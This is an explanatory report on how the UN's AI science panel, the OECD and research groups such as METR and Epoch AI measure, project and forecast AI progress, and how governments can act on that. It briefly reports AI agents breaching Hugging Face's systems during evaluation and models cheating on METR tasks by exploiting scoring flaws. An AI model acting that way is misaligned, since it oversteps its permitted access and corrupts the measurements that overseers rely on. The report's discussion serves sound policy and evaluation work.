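# How international institutions assess projected AI progress and try to get governments to act on it

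## What the United Nations can and cannot do about a projection

Since 2023 the United Nations (UN) has been developing ways to inform the governments of its 193 member states about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. A panel of 40 experts now assesses the technology, and governments meet every year to discuss its findings. Much of this work concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers measure how fast AI is improving and project the trend forward. Governments then have to judge whether the projection justifies spending money, passing laws or negotiating with rivals before the systems exist.

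The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, gathered test results showing rapid progress in its preliminary report of July 2026. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cited a study of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with tools and little supervision. The study found that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. These results stop in spring 2026, and the leading systems have improved further since. The pace creates what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma for governments, which must either act early on thin evidence or wait for clear evidence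 and risk acting too late.

### Projection, scenario and forecast

A **projection** is a statement of where a measured trend leads if stated assumptions hold. One projection in the Panel's report is that agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks if the rate of improvement continues. If an agent can complete tasks of length H today, and that length doubles every d months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). From a hypothetical starting point of eight hours, doubling every seven months gives about 26 hours after one year and 86 after two. Doubling every four months gives 64 hours after one year and 512 after two, or roughly three months of full-time work. Both doubling times come from the same sentence of the Panel's report, and the results differ by a factor of six after two years.

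If the trend changes, for example because of a chip shortage, none of these figures applies, even though whoever made the projection made no mistake. Climate scientists know this problem well. *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's research service, the JRC, reproduces a definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Under that definition, a projection rests on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized".

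A **scenario** is an internally consistent picture of one possible future, usually without a probability. One scenario might be that by 2030 a shortage of electricity has halted the growth of data centres, AI agents are still useful assistants whose work people must check, and the price of using them has risen. Nobody has to think a scenario likely, and the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A ministry uses them to see whether a plan would work in several different futures.

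A **forecast** is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a date, that someone can later score. "There is a 70% chance that an AI agent will complete a month-long software project unaided before the end of 2028" is a forecast, provided its author also specifies what counts as completing one. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. This forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not. The Californian regulator CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* includes the IPCC's definition of a forecast as an attempt to estimate the actual future, usually with probabilities.

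The difference between a projection and a forecast matters most when a government has to make a decision. A projection does not include the probability that its assumption will hold, which is what a finance minister would most like to know. Someone has to estimate that probability, and doing so turns the projection into a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far been wary of taking this step. Its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) covers AI agents that breached the systems of one company, Hugging Face, while another, OpenAI, was evaluating them. The Panel distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might lead to. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and it did not take that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

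### What each UN organ can do

The Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, divides power very unevenly among the organs that might receive a projection.

The **General Assembly** includes every member state, with one vote each. It may discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but states have no duty to follow them. Most of its resolutions pass by consensus after informal negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. It has firmer powers over the organisation itself. It approves the budget, starts studies and creates subsidiary bodies, so it can create a scientific panel on AI. When a question of peace and security calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council. If a veto keeps the Council from addressing a threat, the "Uniting for peace" resolution of 1950 lets the Assembly take it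 up, but only to make recommendations. The Assembly could therefore commission a study of a projection, urge states to prepare, or open talks on a treaty that would bind the states that joined it, but it could not order anyone to stop training a model.

The 15-member **Security Council** can give orders to states, because all UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions. Once it determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can require measures such as cutting economic relations or communications, and it can authorise force. A "threat" can include harm that has not happened yet, and Article 34 allows the Council to investigate situations that might lead to international friction. In principle, a projection could therefore be grounds for binding measures.

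The Security Council's voting procedure makes a binding rule on AI unlikely. A decision on substance needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. A binding rule would therefore affect these two countries most, and either could veto it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, not in votes on enforcement measures. Procedural votes need any nine members, so a majority could put AI on the agenda over a permanent member's objection, but that member could still veto any substantive decision.

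The **Secretary-General**, who heads the UN's staff, can convene people and issue warnings. Article 99 of the Charter formally allows the Secretary-General to alert the Security Council to anything he or she believes "may threaten" international peace and security. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) treats this as a power of early warning because it lets the Secretary-General start a Council discussion. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting.

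Secretaries-General have used Article 99 sparingly. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, note that counts of its use range from four to more than a hundred, depending on how strictly use is defined. Their clearest cases, such as the Congo in 1960, the hostages in Tehran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989, were crises already under way. A projection would be a new kind of reason to invoke the article, though the words "may threaten" allow for it. A warning also does not guarantee a response. In 1976 Kurt Waldheim wrote to the Security Council about the civil war in Lebanon without citing the article, and the Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of that year.

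António Guterres has used the ordinary means of the Secretary-General's office to address AI. At the launch of the Panel's report in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

### Assessing, deliberating and deciding

Assessing means establishing what people know about a question, how well they know it and where experts disagree. Deliberating means that governments compare views on what the evidence implies for them. Deciding means that someone with authority commits to a course of action. For AI, the UN has created a body for assessment, the Panel, and a forum for deliberation, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It has created nothing new for deciding, and the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel says that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is a regulatory body.

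The Dialogue leaves decisions with national governments, regional bodies such as the European Union, the parties to any treaty, and the Security Council if its permanent members allow. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both bodies, the Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, as an input to later talks.

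Confusing these jobs leads people to fear the Panel too much because they take it for a regulator, or to dismiss the Dialogue as talk because they expect it to produce rules. A more serious worry about the Panel is that an assessment every government has read affects which later decisions look reasonable. A state may therefore care a good deal about who writes it, even when the writers cannot order governments to do anything.

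The phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" is meant to calm that worry. It comes from climate science, where the IPCC (2010) used it to describe its own goal, and the IPCC's principles require its reports to be neutral with respect to policy. The General Assembly gave the AI Panel nearly the same instruction. Roughly, a policy-relevant statement describes what would happen under given conditions or policies, and a prescriptive one recommends a policy. "If the current doubling time holds, agents will handle month-long projects by such a year" is policy-relevant, and so is "licensing would delay new models by about six months, and incident reporting would not". "Governments should license the largest models" is prescriptive because it rests on a judgement about how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, and scientists have no special standing to make that judgement for everyone.

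The restriction is partly tactical. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. His *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a fragile balance that institutions must keep to retain their authority: governments need assessments attuned to political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence.

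It is doubtful that anyone can inform policy without ever prescribing it. The IPCC once drew a chart, nicknamed "burning embers", of the warming levels at which it judged various impacts would set in. A reviewer for the United States government thought the chart came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it far too cautious about when danger begins. The AI Panel has the same difficulty on a small scale. Its preliminary report says "Proactive investment is needed" about the poor coverage of the world's languages and cultures in AI systems, which is a recommendation by any ordinary reading. Few governments will mind that recommendation, but a similar one about licensing or pausing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, would meet much more opposition.

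### How AI assessment entered the UN system

The present arrangement began with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that Guterres convened in 2023. It spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussion of AI. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, it concluded that governments lacked a scientifically grounded factual basis for their talks. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all states. The panel would weigh evidence, as the Advisory Body had, but would not recommend policy.

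At the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, governments committed to creating both proposed bodies. They did so in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact did not settle how the bodies would work. Governments agreed on that in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica.

The United Nations widened its exclusion of military AI over successive drafts of *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). The second revision mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Compact. The third, dated 24 June, excluded military AI from the resolution itself. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended the exclusion to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and the final version kept that wording. The Security Council's binding powers concern peace and security,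 yet the UN's scientific body on AI may not examine the military uses that would most obviously concern the Council. Civilian AI can still raise security questions. Although the breach at Hugging Face was a civilian matter, the Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/325, without a vote. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) welcomed it as a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to find. Adoption without a vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, since it requires only that no state ask for a vote. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according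 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, two states abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote.

About 21 months passed between the Compact and the Panel's first report. At the doubling times the Panel cites, the length of software task an agent can complete would have grown 8- to 38-fold in that time. The bodies are also provisional, because under resolution 79/325 the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in 2027.

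## How measurements of AI are turned into projections

Analysts project AI progress by fitting a growth rate to test results and extending it into the future. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many tests into a single number. The Panel used both measures in its preliminary report.

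### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

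METR then connects an AI model to tools through a program called a scaffold. The resulting agent makes six separate attempts at each of the same tasks, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the decline with a curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method as logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the logarithm of the time people need. One way to write the curve is:

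p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b)

Here p(L) is the probability of success on a task of length L, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the probability is 80%.

For example, METR first put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 137 minutes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 26 minutes. Those two points determine the curve, with b at about 0.83. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about 90% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be roughly half a minute. METR does not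 publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short. But a finance ministry that wanted an agent to run a payment system unattended would care far more about the 99% horizon than about the 50% horizon that appears in most headlines.

An AI agent's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, not that it has a 50% chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

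The people METR times are also more like new hires or freelancers than established staff, since they start each task without knowing the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do what a longtime employee does in a day. METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

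A single test stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%, so Epoch AI links tests together. Suppose one student takes an easy exam, another takes a hard exam, and a third takes both. The third student's results show how much harder the hard exam is, so the first two students can be compared even though they never answered the same questions. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to 41 AI benchmarks, or standard tests.

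The index has three quantities: a model's capability C, a benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope a that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its own level. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model would need about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

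Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, not from release dates or the computing power behind each model. Any steady rise over time is therefore a finding, not an assumption of the method. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

The index covers more kinds of test than time horizons do and can be used to compare models released years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, used it to make simple forecasts and proposed it as a way to detect sudden accelerations. But nobody can tell from an index score of 170 how a model would affect a tax office, whereas an official can picture "a task that takes a programmer a week". This is probably why time horizons appear in so many policy documents.

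### From a measurement to a growth rate

With a series of time horizons, analysts can estimate how fast they grow. They use the growth formula from the previous section, here with h0 as the starting horizon and T as the doubling time:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/T)

Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time, T. If the leading model's horizon rises from 50 minutes to 200 minutes in 14 months, it has doubled twice, so T is 7 months.

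METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It decided against an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the data can greatly change its estimated ceiling. Past horizons therefore contain very little information about when growth will stop, which is what a government most needs to know about the trend.

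The doubling time also depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. Most of the change in the estimates came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs.

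The Panel's report showed both measures rising faster. The time horizon's doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6, and growth in the Epoch index rose from 8.1 points a year to 15.3. An improvement on the index as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take about two and a half years at the slower rate and about 16 months at the faster one.

Both measures accelerated despite being built very differently, which is somewhat reassuring because a quirk in METR's choice of tasks could not explain the rise in the index. But they share a weakness. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined tasks with results that are easy to check, and that much of what people do at work is different.

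### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD paper of February 2026 is one of the more careful attempts to turn such measurements into scenarios that ministries can plan with. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine technical experts from universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, and extrapolated trends in task length. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the draft scenarios. The paper covers evidence up to October 2025 and does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

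Four scenarios describe AI in 2030 using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales from 1 to 5 on which 5 is roughly human level. The starting scores reflect the best systems of late 2024. The 2030 scores are hypothetical and illustrate the scenarios.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
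| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In *Progress Stalls*, AI systems in 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with better applications built around them. In *Progress Slows*, they are useful assistants for tasks that take people hours or days, but people still define the tasks and check important decisions. In *Progress Continues*, they complete many month-long professional tasks that need only a computer, within limits that people set. In *Progress Accelerates*, they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag.

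Each scenario also has two variants, because abilities may not improve together. One, "Forgetful AI", is strong at planning and creativity but cannot remember what happens on the job. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as scoring at least at human level on all nine indicators.

Much of the disagreement between the scenarios is about whether the inputs to AI can keep growing. The computing power used to train frontier models had more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this could continue until 2030, which would allow training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Electricity would probably be the first constraint, since a single run might need about 6 gigawatts, when all data centres in the United States were using around 20. But money could run out sooner, because the cost of the computing power for a frontier model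 had been rising 2.8-fold each year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 170. Investors will pay for that only if each generation of models earns enough.

Better methods could make up for some shortage of hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Nobody knows whether researchers will keep finding improvements at that rate, and some of the largest gains may appear only in very large models.

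*Progress Accelerates* depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI development. In late 2025, the evidence on this was conflicting. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, coding assistants helped programmers finish tasks 26% faster. In a trial with experienced developers, AI tools slowed them by about 20%, although the developers believed the tools had helped.

The nine experts mostly expected something between *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out any of the four scenarios and did not assign them probabilities.

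### Working the four rules to June 2030

Each scenario has a simple rule for extending the time horizon. Hobbs and colleagues plotted the results for software tasks on a chart that stops at one month. The figures below are calculated from their rules and do not appear in the OECD paper. They start from GPT-5's time horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success in August 2025 and a doubling time of 7 months, and run for 58 months, to June 2030.

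| Scenario | Rule | Doublings in 58 months | 80% horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 1 | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.8 | about 12 hours |
| Progress Continues | One doubling every 7 months | 8.3 | about 135 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 16.7 | about 47,000 hours |

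For *Progress Continues*, 58 divided by 7 gives 8.29 doublings. Doubling 26 minutes that many times gives about 8,100 minutes, or 135 hours, which is a little over three weeks of full-time work.

For *Progress Slows*, the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 1.3 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 9.1 months and the third 11.8. The time needed for n doublings is 7 × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3 months. Setting this equal to 58 months gives n = 4.8 and a horizon of about 12 hours.

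In *Progress Accelerates*, the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7, so n doublings take 7 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months. This gives 16.7 doublings and a horizon of about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. As n grows, the total time approaches 70 months but never exceeds it, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2031. No real quantity behaves like that, so the rule must fail before then.

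Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate no further than one month, because they doubt that the time horizon is a useful measure beyond that. They define a month as 43,830 minutes, which counts all 24 hours of each day. A person working 40 hours a week would need over four months to work that long. Their days also seem to be 24 hours long, so the 50% horizon of 24 days they give for software tasks under *Progress Continues* would equal 72 eight-hour working days. An official who read it as 24 working days would underestimate the projection by a factor of three. The text also gives GPT-5's starting horizon as 217 minutes, while a table gives 137, probably because someone misread 2 hours 17 minutes as 217 minutes.

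The paper acknowledges that much depends on its assumptions, and calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". By its calculations, *Progress Accelerates* would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

The starting doubling time matters as much. *Progress Continues* keeps the doubling time constant, and replacing its 7 months with the Panel's 4.6 raises the result for June 2030 from 135 hours to about 2,700, or 16 months of full-time work. METR's 89 days would raise it to around 200 working years, far more than *Progress Accelerates* gives with the original doubling time. "Progress continues at current rates" can therefore describe very different projections, depending on which months are used to measure the current rate.

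### What had happened by late 2026

AI progress overtook the *Progress Stalls* scenario at about the time it was published. The scenario's limit, twice GPT-5's original horizon, is about four and a half hours at the 50% level. In February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours according to Lee, but even the bottom of the range exceeds the limit. Using METR's revised figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5 would raise the limit to about seven hours, which is inside the range but well below the central estimate. FrontierMath scores also rose past the scenario's limit, to 88%.

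The horizons alone cannot yet separate the other three scenarios. Starting from 214 minutes in August 2025, the rules for *Progress Slows*, *Progress Continues* and *Progress Accelerates* give 50% horizons of 9.0, 9.6 and 9.9 hours for June 2026. METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month was higher than all three, but how much higher depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Measured from GPT-5, these imply doubling times of about 6.4, 2.5 and 1.7 months. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust.

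By November 2026 the same rules give about 13, 16 and 18 hours, so the scenarios had only just begun to diverge. METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its set contained so few tasks of that length. Its researchers have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and much weaker results on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

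Other evidence counts against *Progress Slows*, at least as a description of the period since 2025. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This bears directly on whether AI would speed up the development of AI, a question the OECD paper could not settle a year earlier.

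The result covers one company, Anthropic, and includes models it has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Even so, there is no sign of the steadily lengthening doubling times that *Progress Slows* requires. The scenario could still come true by 2030 if growth stopped later. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau.

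The strongest case for caution comes from measurements of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled around every five months, close to the benchmark trend, but it was much shorter than on METR's tasks, where GPT-5 had reached about the October horizon more than a year earlier.

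At 80% success, the same curves show almost no growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie outside the range that OpenAI reported. Still, they are consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks they used to fail, while remaining unreliable on short ones. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models, including the two at the top of its own index, real tasks from its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

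The benchmark trend is at least as fast as the *Progress Continues* scenario, so a ministry that plans for a stall or an early slowdown is planning against the evidence. But a time horizon of 16 hours does not mean the ministry can hand an agent two days of an official's work. Success rates on the ministry's own tasks are a better guide to that decision.

### Scenarios that vary more than capability

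In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In an earlier set of five, published in 2023, the office used scenarios differently from the OECD. It varied AI capability together with who owns and can use the systems, how safe they are, how widely people adopt them, and how well countries cooperate. The OECD paper treats investment, regulation and public opinion mainly as possible causes of faster or slower progress.

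The difference matters to a ministry because the same capabilities can create different problems. If agents can do month-long projects in 2030, they would be a serious problem for a competition authority if two companies control them, and a different problem for the police and the security services if anyone can download them. The OECD's scores would be identical in both cases. But the more a scenario includes, the harder it is to tell whether it is coming true. METR's results were enough to rule out *Progress Stalls* within months, but no single measurement could rule out a scenario that covers ownership, safety and international relations.

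### Scenarios and scored forecasts

Hobbs and colleagues called *Progress Stalls* plausible but gave it no probability, so nobody can score their judgment. Forecasters who give probabilities risk a bad score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, gave probabilities for future events. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Under the squared-error rule from the previous section, where 1 is the worst possible score, these forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84.

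A more recent forecast was also too low. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR investigated Anthropic and found a speed-up of about 2. Both forecasts underestimated AI, but two are far too few to show that forecasters generally do.

People can't settle whether a forecast is on track unless they agree beforehand which measure counts. *AI 2027*, a detailed, dated scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is an example. Zvi looks at how much AI speeds up research and considers METR's findings several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam looks at how long a task agents can complete in real research work and considers the timeline much too fast. Both may be right, since they are comparing different things.

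The main argument for attaching probabilities to the scenarios is that officials have to assume some when they set budgets, even if nobody writes them down. Suppose a government could spend 100 million euros on preparations that would prevent a loss of 1 billion euros if *Progress Accelerates* came true and would otherwise be worthless. Leaving aside risk aversion, the spending is worthwhile if the scenario has more than a 10% chance. Calling the scenario "plausible" doesn't settle whether to spend the money, because the word could mean 2% or 50%. Without a number from experts, officials will supply their own, perhaps by giving all four scenarios equal weight or by treating the middle two as the sensible ones.

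There are good reasons to hesitate before assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The nine experts had little confidence in their own predictions, and an average of their guesses would look far more precise than it was. The four scenarios also do not cover every possibility, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. According to the OECD paper, policy could itself cause progress to stall, so the probability of a stall depends partly on what the governments reading the paper do. And if an international body published a 30% chance of *Progress Accelerates*, its member states would probably spend their meetings disputing the number.

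These objections are stronger against putting a probability on a whole scenario than against asking narrow questions with a clear outcome, such as whether METR's 80% horizon for software tasks will pass 12 hours before July 2030. If it did, AI would be beyond the level that *Progress Slows* gives for that date. Forecasters could answer such questions separately for a world with new restrictions on AI and one without them. The Forecasting Research Institute now puts questions about AI to a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which bodies that write scenarios could use as a model.

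Governments could also use scores to decide whom to listen to next time. The tournament's experts did badly on the Olympiad question, but they did better than the superforecasters, and anyone can check by how much. The OECD's nine experts also disagreed with one another in 2025, but the paper gives no probabilities from any of them, so readers cannot tell which of them better anticipated the following year.

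## The UN scientific panel on AI

The Panel writes for all 193 members of the UN, most of which lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves, whereas the OECD wrote its scenarios for a group of mostly rich countries. António Guterres said in February 2026 that the Panel would let every state "engage on an equal footing" whatever its technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it makes no measurements of its own. What it can tell governments about future AI therefore depends on what other people have published and how much of that its 40 members are willing to endorse.

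### Choosing the members

The UN held an open call for panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and says it received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the 40 seats. Governments could nominate people, and the UN gave those nominations "due consideration", but the Secretary-General drew up the final list and the General Assembly appointed the people on it. The members' three-year terms began on 12 February 2026.

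In June 2025, negotiators added two limits to the third draft of the panel's founding resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*: no more than two members may share a nationality, and UN employees may not serve. China, Germany and the United States each have two members. Another 34 countries have one each, leaving 156 UN member states with none.

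Panel members serve as individuals, and the UN classes them as experts on mission, a legal status under which each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise gives little protection to a scientist whose research grants come from a government that dislikes a finding. Some members come from the private sector, and all must disclose financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Disclosure helps others decide when to give a member's view less weight, but it does not by itself stop someone with a stake in an AI company from helping to write about AI companies.

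The members elected two co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Yoshua Bengio of Canada is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Maria Ressa of the Philippines is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize. The choice fits a late draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025), which called for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, with up to three vice-chairs.

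The members also organise their own work. In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres tells them that within a few months they would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. In about three months, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

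*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, notes that Panel members are unpaid. It warns that scientists in poorer countries may already be too stretched to take part, which would lower the quality of the research. Recruitment does not seem to have suffered, since eight of the 40 members are from African countries. But those members may work elsewhere, and the membership list doesn't show who had time to draft.

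### Staff, money and independence

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The secretariat includes staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture. The UN says the secretariat's role is "enabling" and that it does not direct the scientific work.

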